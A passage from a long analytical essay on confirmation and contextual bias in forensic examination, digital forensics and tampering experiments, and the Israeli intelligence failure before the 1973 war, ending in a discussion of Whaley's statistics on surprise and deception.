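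Of the 84 volunteers who picked somebody, 51% picked the man with the criminal record, 26% the man who was in prison and 23% the coastguard. If the biographies had made no difference, each would have received about a third. The imprisoned man had a perfect alibi but was picked about as often as the coastguard, perhaps because volunteers noticed that he was a prisoner and missed the date. Only 21 of the 149 volunteers made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had read.

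In a parallel task the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, supposedly from the software. Volunteers rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the robber's, but they chose the three candidates almost equally often. The experiment can't show why the biographies affected the choices and the scores did not, because all the faces in one task were Black and all those in the other were white.

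There was also no group that saw the three faces without biographies. We therefore know that a criminal record redirected accusations towards one man, but not whether it increased their number. Because the guilty man was never on the list, every accusation was a false positive, so the experiment cannot distinguish a change in how readily people made accusations from a reduced ability to tell the guilty man from innocent ones.

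Fingerprint examiners face a similar list when they search a database. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and others shuffled the search results before examiners saw them. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

### Experts compared with novices

Many of these participants were students or members of the public, and professionals might resist a misleading story. The evidence is mixed. Stewart and Kukucka cite one direct comparison, in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and undergraduates equally at a mock crime scene. But Curley and colleagues describe a fingerprint experiment by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim in which novices were more easily influenced than experts and made 46 errors, compared with the experts' four. The novices (86 medical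 students) outnumbered the experts, but not by enough to explain the gap. Langenburg and his co-authors still concluded that context can bias some specialists, mostly on complex comparisons.

Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) studied cognitive bias in expert and novice examiners in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*. The main results appear in Pena's 2019 dissertation, *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience, and Stimulus Material*. Experts were significantly more accurate than novices overall, but their advantage was limited to fingerprints. On footwear impressions, they were no better than novices at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Pena concluded that procedures which blind examiners or redact their paperwork need more research, with experts and a wider range of material, "to yield measurable effects of cognitive bias".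 In other words, the experiment did not produce a clear bias effect that those procedures could remove.

Pena thinks researchers should be careful about using novices to study bias, which seems right. A novice who can barely do the task has little to go on except the story. Experiments on novices may therefore overstate how much a story would sway an expert on an easy pair, while still giving a fairly good picture of what happens on a pair the expert finds nearly unreadable.

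Curley and colleagues report that Kerstholt and others also found no effect of case information on professional shoe print examiners. The same research group looked at real firearms cases in which a second examiner checked the first. The second examiner was more likely to conclude that the suspect's gun had fired the bullets, although the group had expected the first, who knew more about the case, to be more biased. A checker who knows little about the crime may still know or guess that a colleague has found a match.

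### The print from Madrid

The best-known field case involves the same weakness. After the train bombings of March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI a latent print from a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database and got 20 candidates. An examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and other examiners at the FBI Laboratory agreed. Agents arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks, until Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

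In a 2006 report, the US Justice Department's inspector general traced the start of the error to the search itself. Very large databases tend to return close look-alikes, and Mayfield's print was unusually similar to Daoud's. The examiners found about ten points of real resemblance. After that, the inspector general concluded, they began to see further features in the blurred latent print because those features were present in Mayfield's clear one, and they explained away the differences. This circular reasoning is confirmation bias rather than contextual bias, because the misleading influence came from the comparison and required no details about the suspect.

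The checkers repeated the mistake partly because they saw the same resemblance and partly because the laboratory's procedure let them know that a colleague had already declared a match, which made their agreement much weaker evidence. *More Than Zero* (2005), a law article on fingerprint errors, notes that defence experts also endorsed the wrong identification, as they did in the case of Stephan Cowans, who served six and a half years for shooting a Boston police officer before DNA evidence cleared him.

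Mayfield is a Muslim convert and had represented, in a custody dispute, a man convicted of terrorism offences. The inspector general found that the examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the identification, though accounts of the case often treat his background as the cause of the error. By the time the Spanish police told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative, investigators had learned about his background. The inspector general thought this knowledge had probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider the match properly.

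So the case is weaker evidence than it first appears that a suggestive story creates false matches, and stronger evidence that it makes them harder to correct. None of the experiments described above tests this second effect, because participants never received a credible objection to a verdict they had already given.

### Small samples, missing controls and useful context

Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed this literature in 2019. According to a summary on CSAFE's website, they covered 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Some tested whether irrelevant case information affected examiners, for example whether clothes found with a skeleton influenced an anthropologist's judgment of its sex. Others tested procedures, such as comparing a crime scene hair with hairs from several people instead of only one suspect's.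 Cooper and Meterko concluded that trained and experienced scientists can be susceptible to bias.

Cooper and Meterko also found, as Curley and colleagues relate, that many samples were too small or too narrow, that some researchers used statistical tests whose assumptions their data did not meet, and that none of the studies described how participants were randomly assigned to conditions. The studies also differed in how much participants knew about the purpose, so some people may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. Because most of the studies share these weaknesses, the number that found an effect is not very persuasive.

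In a well-known study, Dror and Hampikian reused a mixed DNA sample from a real gang rape case in which one attacker had testified against another man in return for a lighter sentence. The original analysts, who knew about the testimony, had concluded that they could not exclude that man as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the sample to 17 other analysts without the story. Twelve excluded him, four called the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original conclusion. The study had no control group of new analysts who were given the story, so it can't establish that the story caused the difference.

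The testimony's apparently large effect is uncertain, because the 17 analysts also disagreed among themselves and none of them saw the sample with the story. Curley and colleagues cite two exercises in which 69 and 108 laboratories interpreted the same DNA mixtures and often reached different answers with no suggestive story involved. The original analysts may have been biased by the story, or they may have reached an unusual interpretation without it, as one of the 17 did. Separating the two explanations would require giving the story to a random half of a new group of analysts.

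Newer experiments address part of this criticism. Hamnett and Dror, and Stewart and Kukucka, assigned stories at random, and both found effects in the predicted direction. Taylor and colleagues also found such effects with professional analysts. But the experiments closest to real work are the smallest. Charlton explains that he could use only experts whose old casework he could obtain in secret, which limited him to six. Curley and colleagues want psychologists and forensic scientists to design larger experiments together and run them in normal working conditions. Until someone runs them, the size of the effect in casework will remain unknown.

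Another objection is that context sometimes helps. Curley and colleagues cite forensic scientists who argue that an examiner who knows nothing about a case may run useless tests or answer the wrong question, and that a good examiner should seek information from investigators and update her beliefs. Hamnett and Dror agree in part, and much of the disagreement goes away once we consider which decision the information is for. They would hide case information from the person who reads the drug screen, but not from the person who decides which tests to order, because the circumstances of a death are relevant to that choice.

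Stewart and Kukucka reject the claim that examiners should let a confession influence a comparison because confessions are usually true. They argue that a correct verdict reached this way has no value as expert evidence, since it did not come from the examiner's expertise. The wrongful rape conviction of Josiah Sutton is an example of the double counting that Thompson warns about. Curley and colleagues, drawing on Thompson, report that the victim's identification of Sutton influenced the interpretation of the DNA, and that knowledge of the DNA result may in turn have influenced her testimony.

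### Describing the trace before seeing the suspect

If context helps some decisions and harms others, a laboratory can control when each person receives it. Forensic scientists proposed this for DNA in 2008 under the name sequential unmasking, and Dror and Kukucka published a broader version in 2021. An examiner first studies the crime scene trace by itself and records what she sees, including whether the trace is good enough to use. She then receives the suspect's sample and must document any later change to her description. She receives relevant information that is likely to sway her as late as possible, and she never receives irrelevant information.

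The method is a direct response to what went wrong with the Madrid print. An examiner who has already written down the features of a blurred latent print can't add new ones unnoticed after looking at a clear print. But the method would not have removed the ten genuine resemblances, and it would not have helped the checkers unless the laboratory also hid the first verdict from them.

Charlton's thesis provides some evidence that the order matters. Fingerprint examiners counted the points where ridges end or divide in crime scene marks, sometimes seeing the mark alone and sometimes beside a comparison print. Seeing the comparison print changed their counts, more for some marks than for others. This supports the reasoning behind the method, but a different count need not lead to a different verdict.

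There is much less evidence that staged release makes verdicts more accurate. Any experiment with a group that saw no story in effect tests withholding the story completely. In Hamnett and Dror's toxicology experiment, students who saw no story made fewer errors on every sample. Pena's dissertation, which dealt with blinding and redaction directly, found no measurable benefit. Stewart and Kukucka recommend the staged procedure for facial recognition but give no figure for how many errors it prevents.

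Busey and Dror point out that a suspect's print can direct an examiner's attention to real details in a poor trace that she would otherwise overlook. A strict rule against revising her first description of the trace would lose those details, but unlimited revision would allow circular reasoning again. Stewart and Kukucka accept revisions as long as they are on record, and for facial recognition they suggest hiding the software's scores until the user has recorded a decision. They say this would not necessarily prevent bias, but anyone who read the file could see a large change of mind after the scores appeared.

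## Digital forensic examiners analysing the same hard drive

In most of the experiments described so far, examiners received a trace to judge. A digital forensic examiner has to find the traces first. She receives a copy of a suspect's phone or hard drive, decides which of its thousands of files to open, and writes a report on what happened. A misleading account of the case could therefore affect what evidence she finds as well as how she interprets it.

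Nina Sunde, a lecturer at the Norwegian Police University College, and Itiel Dror tested digital forensic examiners for bias in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics* (2021). Sunde said in a Forensic Focus interview, *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*, that she had looked for earlier research on bias in digital forensics and found none.

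### One drive and four stories

Sunde and Dror gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file and a scenario about a leak of confidential information. The file held the usual contents of a work computer, including documents, e-mails, chats and browsing records. According to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*, the file was three gigabytes, most of the examiners were Norwegian, and they had four to five hours to analyse the file and write a report. Bastian adds in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* that they had to work without consulting colleagues.

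A control group received only the scenario. The other three groups also received a story about the suspect. In the strong-guilt story he had confessed, and in the weak-guilt story he had sided with the workers in a wage conflict. The third story suggested that he was innocent.

Sunde and Dror chose 11 traces on the drive and compared how many each examiner had documented. Some, such as e-mails and chats, were easy to find and others took a deeper search, but Bastian notes that all required only basic skills. The comparison covered observation (whether the examiner found the trace), interpretation (what she took it to mean) and conclusion. For example, two examiners might find the same e-mail with a spreadsheet attached, but one might read it as routine business and the other as the leak.

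The design follows a framework for measuring experts proposed in *A Hierarchy of Expert Performance* (Dror, 2016). The framework separates consistency from susceptibility to bias, observations from conclusions, and differences between experts from one expert's differences over time, which makes eight combinations. Each examiner analysed the drive once, so the experiment covers only the four combinations that compare different people. It does not measure how often an examiner would find the same traces if given the same drive again.

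Examining a hard drive is much closer than comparing fingerprints to the work of a language-model investigator, which also searches files and logs without a list of what to look for and then writes a conclusion. But Sunde and Dror varied only the story and gave every group the same drive, so their experiment can't show how examiners respond to a planted trace.

### Most traces after a weak suspicion

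None of the examiners found all 11 traces. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that 26% found one to four, 66% found five to eight and 8% found eight to ten (the last two ranges overlap in the article). These shares imply that examiners missed between 35% and 62% of the traces on average, whatever story they had heard.

| Group | Story | Traces found | Agreement within the group |
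|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Suggested that the suspect was innocent | Fewest | 0.44 |
| Control | None | More than innocence | Lower than 0.44 |
| Strong guilt | Suspect had confessed | Very close to control | 0.51 |
| Weak guilt | Suspect took the workers' side in a wage conflict | Most | Lower than 0.44 |

Sunde and Dror say the weak-guilt group found significantly more traces, though Forensic Magazine does not identify the comparison group. They concluded that the confession did not lead examiners to find more traces. They interpreted the innocence group's low count as a bias towards finding less, but neither Forensic Magazine nor Bastian reports a significance test for that difference. Both sources describe the stories as affecting what examiners observed, and neither reports an effect on interpretations or conclusions.

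If the 53 examiners were split evenly, each of the four groups had 13 or 14 people. An experiment with groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Based on the reported spread, a standard deviation here was roughly two traces. If a story made examiners miss one more of the 11 traces on average, the experiment would usually not have detected it, so the similar counts in the control and strong-guilt groups do not show that confessions have no effect. Four groups also allow six pairwise comparisons. If the stories had no effect, the chance of at least one comparison looking significant would be about one in five without a correction for multiple comparisons.

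The order of the groups is also odd. If suggestions of guilt make examiners search harder for guilt, a confession should do so more than a wage conflict. Perhaps a confession makes the case seem closed, while a vague motive makes an examiner curious. That explanation is plausible, but it comes after the results, and a new experiment would have to predict the pattern in advance. (The confession in Dror and Charlton's fingerprint experiment had no visible effect either.)

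### Whether finding more is a bias

Sunde and Dror describe the guilt groups as biased to find more evidence. However, the traces were on the drive, and documenting a real trace is not an error. If a good report should include all 11 traces, the weak-guilt group did the best work and the innocence group did the worst. The count resembles a miss rate, but it can't reveal false positives because it includes only traces that were on the drive. To measure false positives, an experimenter would have to check the reports for claims that the drive does not support.

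The total also doesn't show whether a search favoured one side. An examiner who finds six traces pointing to the suspect and none pointing away from him gets the same score as one who finds three of each, although only the first searched in the one-sided way that defines confirmation bias. Counting the two kinds of trace separately would show the difference.

The innocence story may also have made examiners search less, or it may have made them dismiss more of what they saw. Examiners had to document the findings they considered relevant, so in the reports, one who opened a chat and thought it unimportant would look the same as one who never opened it. A log of the files each examiner opened would help distinguish these explanations.

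The wage conflict may be relevant to the examiner's task. It does not change what is on the drive, but it gives an examiner names and topics to search for, which can be useful in an open-ended search. Sunde and Dror recommended restricting examiners to information relevant to their task. In the interview, Sunde was more cautious. She said that what counts as irrelevant probably has to be decided case by case, that the drive itself is full of context that can bias an examiner, and that starting with too little information is "like walking into a library". She also doubted that safeguards that work for fingerprint examiners would necessarily work in digital forensics.

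Sunde prefers that examiners write down competing hypotheses and record the evidence for each. Many participants said they had worked from hypotheses, but the vast majority had done so only in their heads. She considers it plausible that just thinking about hypotheses does not prevent bias. The experiment only slightly supports this, because it did not compare examiners assigned to write down their hypotheses with examiners assigned not to. Few rules require examiners to write hypotheses down. A study of digital forensic practice, presented in slides from the digital forensics research conference DFRWS (2025), found few formal regulations aimed at bias, and most of those were indirect.

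### Disagreement among examiners who heard the same story

Sunde and Dror also measured how far the examiners within each group agreed. Forensic Magazine reports that values of 0.80 or more on their coefficient count as strong and values below 0.667 as inadequate. These are the customary thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

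A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The highest values were 0.51 and 0.44, for observations in the strong-guilt and innocence groups. If examiners found each trace about half the time, two examiners picked at random would disagree by chance on five or six of the 11 traces, and these values would mean that they disagreed on about three. Agreement on interpretations and conclusions was also low, according to Bastian.

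The low agreement between examiners is the firmer of Sunde and Dror's two main findings, because it doesn't depend on small differences between groups. It also helps explain why those differences are hard to measure. When examiners given the same background information find such different traces, the average number found by a group of 13 can shift by about one by chance.

A replication able to detect a difference of one trace would need about 63 examiners per group, or about 250 for all four stories. Sunde recruited 65, of whom 53 finished, and found even that demanding. A study would need fewer examiners if each one analysed several small drives, with the stories rotated among the drives as Howard and colleagues rotated labels among face pairs, because differences between people would matter less. Some of the drives could contain a planted trace, to test whether a suggestive story makes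 examiners more likely to accept it.

### Questions with known answers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a larger test with no suggestive stories. In *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*, Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues (2022) gave a copy of a Windows hard drive to 102 people who said they did digital forensics at work. In the scenario, a company suspected a new employee of stealing intellectual property. Participants had 24 multiple-choice questions to answer and could skip any without penalty.

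Across all the questions, the published counts add up to 77% right, 14% wrong and 9% skipped. Every participant got at least one question wrong. Results varied widely by question, as these examples show.

| Question | Right | Wrong | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version of Windows is on the drive? | 102 | 0 | 0 |
| Does any of the listed malware appear to be present? | 72 | 15 | 15 |
| Are there any Korean word-processor documents, and when did the last one change? | 31 | 56 | 15 |
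| How large was the installation of a file-storage program? | 19 | 17 | 66 |
| How many times was a particular program in use on the screen? | 12 | 81 | 9 |

The Korean question is the most useful here because the misleading information came from the examiners' own software. The drive contained a Linux file listing the byte patterns that identify document types, including the Korean type. Most commercial forensic tools misidentify this file as a Korean document. Of the 87 people who answered, 64% were wrong. Guttman and colleagues did not record how anyone reached an answer, so some may have erred for other reasons, but the false hit is a likely cause.

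Something similar happened in a parallel test on a phone. The question was how many Wi-Fi access points the phone had logged, regardless of how many the examiner's tools had found, and 48 of 77 people answered wrongly. *Tool induced biases?* (Andersen, Sunde and Porter, 2025) discusses misleading displays in forensic tools as a distinct source of bias.

Guttman and colleagues' results shouldn't be used as an error rate for the field, which they did not set out to establish. Only 102 of the 450 people who registered for the hard-drive test submitted answers, and those who finished may have been more able or more patient than the rest. The questions also told examiners what to look for, while Sunde and Dror's task was open-ended. This may be one reason people did better on the questions than at finding the 11 traces, although the two drives differed too much for a direct comparison.

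### Forged browsing histories

In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Felix Freiling and Leonhard Hösch (2018) tested whether students in a university digital forensics course could tell if someone had tampered with a hard drive, a question neither of the earlier experiments put to examiners. The students first altered a copy of a drive so that it looked as if somebody had visited a website and downloaded images from it in the past. They then received a mixture of forged and genuine copies and had to say which were forged.

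Hösch described the procedure in the Forensic Focus talk *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*. In the first round, the 13 students could change any part of the copy. In the second, they could only write a program, which the researchers ran on the machine with full privileges. Some students dropped out in the second round. The researchers told the students that a copy was equally likely to be forged or genuine.

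The students correctly identified every forgery and all but one of the genuine copies. Most of the clues came from log files, and some forgers had left their tampering scripts on the drive. One forger deleted all the logs, which made the tampering obvious but hard to prove, and that copy took the longest to analyse.

The single error came from a student who had spent the second-longest time on an analysis. The student found log entries showing that the computer had stopped synchronising its clock, and decided that this could never happen on a genuine copy. It had happened without any tampering, for reasons the researchers still couldn't explain. Hösch remarked that anyone who searches long enough will find something hard to explain. An examiner who already suspects a forgery is likely to take such an oddity as proof.

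The perfect detection record is limited evidence of a low miss rate. The 13 students submitted fewer than 26 forgeries over the two rounds, and even 26 detections out of 26 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 11%. The forgers were students too, and Hösch thought that an intelligence service with staff, money and experience might do much better. The analysts had just attempted the same forgery and knew which website was in question. In casework, forged drives are presumably much rarer than one in two, and usually nobody tells the examiner to look for them.

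The students also had plenty of time. The average analysis took 680 minutes for a forgery and 386 for a genuine copy that the student judged correctly. Sunde and Dror's examiners had less than five hours for their entire investigation, so they could hardly have made such a check as well. Hösch was somewhat encouraged that forging took longer than detecting, and suggested that if an analyst finds no sign of tampering after some time, there may be none. But more careful forgeries also took longer to detect, and his curve relating the two efforts rested on six data points. Relying on his suggestion would be risky against a skilled adversary, whose forgeries an analyst is most likely to miss.

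According to Forensic Focus' *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments*, the research group later ran further experiments, including two as contests at the DFRWS conference to attract more participants. In a 2019 task, students had to remove evidence instead of adding it, which is denial rather than deception.

An examiner can also ask how easily someone could have altered each record she relies on. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (2024) proposes a scoring system for this, because researchers have paid more attention to simplifying event timelines than to deliberate manipulation. Under such a system, an entry that any user could edit would carry less weight than one that an intruder would struggle to reach.

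## Israeli intelligence before the October 1973 war

The students who examined forged hard drives knew that a copy was as likely to be forged as genuine, but intelligence analysts rarely know how often an adversary is trying to deceive them, and they have to judge events as they unfold. In the autumn of 1973, Israel's military intelligence branch watched Egyptian and Syrian forces gather on two fronts and kept reporting that war was improbable. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The war killed 2,688 Israeli soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*.

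A commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, investigated the failure. It heard more than 90 witnesses and accepted written comments from 188 other people, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Full Agranat Report Released*. The Agranat Commission's interim report (1974) put the main blame on military intelligence. The commission's members knew how events had turned out and many witnesses had careers to protect, so readers should treat both the verdict and the testimony with some caution. Much of the testimony became public only decades later.

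### The belief that Egypt would wait

Military intelligence worked from a set of assumptions known as "the conception". According to the commission, these were that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force by hitting its airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. An analyst who was confident that Egypt would not attack could therefore be confident that Syria would not launch an all-out attack either.

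The first assumption was usefully definite, because analysts could check what aircraft Egypt had, but it depended on a presumption about what Egypt wanted from a war. A government may start a war it expects to lose if the fighting will improve its position in later negotiations. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, American analysts considered whether Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, might start a war he knew he would lose militarily, but they also concluded that there would be no attack.

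The army also based its defence plans on a promise from Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, that he would give enough warning of an all-out attack for an orderly call-up of the reserves. It had no detailed plan for its regular troops to stop a simultaneous surprise attack on both fronts by themselves. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

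### Signs of war and the explanations for them

The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned of an attack in three waves, according to ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*. Two of these waves passed without an attack. In late 1972 and early 1973, the war plans were incomplete and there were no reports of preparations at the front. From late April to early June 1973, the main plan was ready, but there were still few reports of preparations, and the Soviet Union had asked for a postponement.

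By early October, the Egyptian and Syrian preparations were plain to see. The Agranat Commission describes a deployment along the front lines that was unprecedented in its size and its orientation towards the fronts. Israeli military intelligence took the Egyptian build-up for a large exercise like earlier ones, and the Syrian build-up for a defensive measure.

The chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, accepted both explanations. In testimony quoted by Ynetnews, he said that military intelligence had assessed that "Egypt is holding a drill but has no war aspirations", and that he had repeatedly said Syria would not attack alone. Military intelligence had seen such drills before.

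Each explanation was reasonable by itself, but both had to be true in the same week. The conception should have made this coincidence more worrying, because if Syria would fight only alongside Egypt, a simultaneous build-up on both fronts was what preparations for war would look like. Elazar instead reasoned that because Egypt was only exercising, Syria's forces could not be preparing to attack, so he never counted the Syrian build-up as evidence about Egypt.

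Russian families also left Egypt and Syria shortly before the war. A diplomatic quarrel might have explained their departure, but an exercise would not. The Jerusalem Post reports that Agranat wrote to Zeira, faulting him for not fully disclosing the intelligence about the evacuation. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that an intelligence officer who warned that Syria would attack was reprimanded.

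On Friday 5 October, confidence within military intelligence began to waver, but its summary still gave war a "low probability", and even one "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, Zeira reported, based on new intelligence, that the enemy would attack at 18.00. The attack came at about 14.00, and the four-hour error further disrupted the deployment of the regular forces, particularly along the Suez Canal.

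A "low probability" estimate is not necessarily wrong if the event happens, since events with a probability of 10% do happen. The larger mistake may have been to treat a low probability as a reason to do nothing, which looked safe because of the promise of a later warning. The Agranat Commission thought that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up of the reserves at the start of the week, and an extensive one by Friday morning even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. It thought, in effect, that his threshold for acting was too high given what Israel stood to lose.

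### Evidence of confirmation bias

The commission's explanation, a "doctrinaire adherence" to the conception, amounts to confirmation bias. Its best evidence concerns Brigadier General Arye Shalev, who ran the research department. Shalev testified that he had been willing to reassess the conception from time to time. But the commission found from his department's documents and his remarks in discussions that his evaluations had never departed from it. The documents are better evidence than his recollection, which is unreliable for the same reason as examiners' reports of their own bias.

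However, sticking to a belief is not always bias. An analyst with good reasons to think war unlikely should require strong evidence before she changes her mind, and the conception had held up through two waves of warnings. She would be biased if she accepted favourable evidence more easily than unfavourable evidence, or avoided a test that might prove her wrong. Military intelligence seems to have shown the first kind of bias when it accepted that the deployment was an exercise, even though the deployment was larger than in any earlier exercise.

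American analysts had made no promise to the Israeli army and had less reason to defend the conception, yet they reached the same wrong conclusion. The evidence may have been more ambiguous than it looks today, or they may have given too much weight to Israel's opinion of its own neighbours.

Some researchers have looked for an explanation in Zeira's personality. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) describes a psychological study suggesting that he was uncomfortable with ambiguity and extremely sure that Israel was the stronger military power. This is suggestive, but it is easy to find flaws in someone's character after a famous mistake, and an officer with the same traits who had correctly predicted peace would probably not have been studied.

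### An exercise as a disguise

The analysts may instead have reasoned fairly well from evidence that Egypt had staged for them. The Agranat Commission itself says that the enemy misled the Israeli army "under the guise of an exercise". Egypt also hid its plan from most of its own officers. On 4 October, two days before the attack, at least 93% of them did not know that it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*.

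Besides preventing leaks, this secrecy could mislead foreign intelligence services. An officer who believed he was on an exercise would say so to his colleagues and family, and would behave accordingly. A foreign service that overheard him would have collected a sincere but false account, and checking the honesty of individual sources would not have exposed the error.

It is less clear how far Egypt designed the exercise around Israeli beliefs. In *Zaskoczenie strategiczne Jom Kippur*, a Polish study, Smyrgala (2024) finds the Israeli side thoroughly investigated and its account persuasive, but complains of a lack of work on the attackers' intelligence services and what they may have known of the Israeli leadership's thinking. If Egypt knew about the conception, the exercise was a deception aimed at a known weakness; otherwise, it was ordinary cover that happened to suit what the analysts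 already believed.

The deception was also imperfect. The deployment did not look like earlier exercises, and an exercise did not explain the Russian evacuation. The disguise therefore can't fully explain the failure, though it explains how analysts could mistake the preparations for an exercise. Always suspecting deception would not solve the problem, because it leads to the opposite error of treating missing evidence as proof of concealment, as American analysts did with Iraq's weapons in 2002.

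### Warnings that came too early

Warnings in the spring of 1973 may have made the October ones less credible. The Israeli army raised its readiness that spring, and no war came. Zeira had thought an attack unlikely, and he seemed to have been right.

It was sensible to trust a source less after two waves of warnings that came to nothing, but only somewhat less. According to ICT, there had been few or no reports of preparations at the front during those waves. In October, the warnings coincided with an unprecedented deployment, so the outcome of the earlier warnings was a poor guide.

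The spring warnings may have been accurate. If Egypt and Syria planned a war and then postponed it, a source who reported the plan was telling the truth, but his record would look the same as that of a source who had invented it. Analysts who judge warnings only by whether war follows will underrate some of their best informants.

### Listening devices that were switched off

Documents declassified since the 1970s have shifted attention to what Zeira's superiors knew. Israel had secret listening devices that it called the "special means of collection". According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, military intelligence had used them only intermittently since June 1973, testing them for a few hours every few weeks, because it feared detection. Only Zeira could order them activated. Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, considers them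 the key to understanding the surprise.

Bar-Joseph (2013), in *The "Special Means of Collection"*, uses these documents to describe a breakdown in communication among Israel's leaders over whether the devices were operating. He thinks this is the missing part of the explanation for why Israel called up its reserves too late despite having so much information.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader puts the chance of war at 10%, and that the devices, if switched on, would pick up signs of a real attack 80% of the time and never produce a false sign. If he believes they are on and hears nothing, he should lower his estimate to about 2%, but if they are actually off, the silence is not evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 10%. A leader who wrongly thought the devices were working could therefore reason correctly and still become far too confident that war was not coming.

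The devices are also the best evidence of a one-sided search, because Zeira could have used them as a test and did not. The Agranat Commission said that he showed "exaggerated caution" in failing to take measures that might have revealed important information. But he had a reason for caution, because Israel would have lost the devices if Egypt had discovered them. They also might not have produced a warning, because so few Egyptian officers knew about the attack.

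Historians disagree about Zeira's motives. Raz's *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* examines whether he deliberately misled Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, when he led them to believe that the devices were working. Bar-Joseph, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, calls Zeira's conduct a mystery that is unlikely to be fully solved. Whatever his motive, his conduct kept a reason for doubt from the people who had to decide.

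The structure of Israeli intelligence made such an omission more damaging. Military intelligence was the only Israeli body that evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet all received the same assessment. Officials who agreed because they had read the same assessment provided no more confirmation than the FBI examiners who knew that a colleague had already matched the Madrid print.

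The documents are strong evidence of a failure of communication about the devices, and good evidence of excessive attachment to the conception. The effects of the exercise and the false alarms are plausible but harder to establish, because there is no record of how analysts would have judged the same build-up without them. Any one of these factors might have been enough to cause the intelligence failure, or all of them might have been needed. Laboratory tests of analysts can vary one factor at a time, but a historical event can't be repeated with one factor changed, such as having the devices switched on.

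### Whaley's catalogue of surprise attacks

One failure cannot show how often analysts fail. In *Stratagem* (1969), the American political scientist Barton Whaley tried to count surprise attacks in sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968. He listed 68 cases in which strategic surprise, strategic deception or both opened a war, a campaign or a major battle, and thought this list was very probably almost complete. He added 47 selected examples of tactical surprise or deception and, for contrast, 53 battles with specific evidence of neither.

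Whaley counted deception when the attacker intended to mislead the victim, and surprise when the victim failed to foresee the attack, so either could occur without the other. The table gives his counts, excluding the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, which he added too late to include in most of his analysis.

| | Strategic cases | Tactical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise and deception | 49 | 25 |
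| Surprise without deception | 11 | 19 |
| Deception without surprise | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 67 | 47 |

Deception accompanied 49 of the 60 strategic surprises (82%), and 49 of the 56 strategic deceptions (88%) ended in surprise. Whaley concluded that deception has at least an 80% chance of achieving surprise, almost regardless of the victim's own skill at deception. Earlier work on surprise had followed Roberta Wohlstetter, who argued in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor that genuine signals get lost among irrelevant ones. Whaley thought deception explained most strategic surprises better.

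He also found that the victim had received more or less specific warnings in every case, and that the attacker's secrecy was the main cause of at most four strategic surprises. The warnings in 1973 are therefore not evidence that Israel's analysts were unusually poor. It would be more useful to know how many similar warnings arrive when no attack is coming.

Whaley's figures on false alarms give some support to the idea that earlier warnings hurt Israel. False alerts preceded 17 of 102 surprise attacks (17%), compared with 3 of 61 operations without surprise (5%). In at least five of those 17 cases, some of the earlier warnings had been authentic, and the attacker had postponed the attack. Such delays are common. Of 162 operations with a planned date, 44% started late and 5% started early, even though Whaley counted every uncertain case as punctual. Still, 85 of the 102 surprises followed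 no false alert, so surprise does not require a false alarm.

In ten of his cases, the victim obtained detailed papers about the attacker's plans. In five, the attacker had planted the papers, and the victims believed them every time. In the other five, the attacker had lost genuine papers, and the victims rejected them four times. The victims were therefore right in only one case of ten, while random guessing would have been right in five on average. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the histories may omit forgeries that victims quickly exposed.

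By Whaley's categories, the place of the attack surprised the victim in 72% of 108 surprise operations, the time in 66%, and the enemy's intention to attack in only a third. In 1973 Israel misjudged both the time and the intention, and the second of these mistakes was the less common. Chaim Bar-Lev, a former chief of staff, thought that timing was the only surprise, but Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, argues that the place and method of the attack may also have surprised Israel.

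### The missing denominator

The 88% is a share of the deceptions that Whaley found, and his method was more likely to miss failed ones. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he explains that only six cases came to him labelled "deception". About halfway through his research, he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. This helped him uncover hidden deceptions, but a battle without surprise did not prompt the same search.

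They are also less likely to leave a record in the first place. An enemy may never notice a false rumour, and a commander has little reason to describe in his memoirs a trick that achieved nothing. The effect on the rate could be large:

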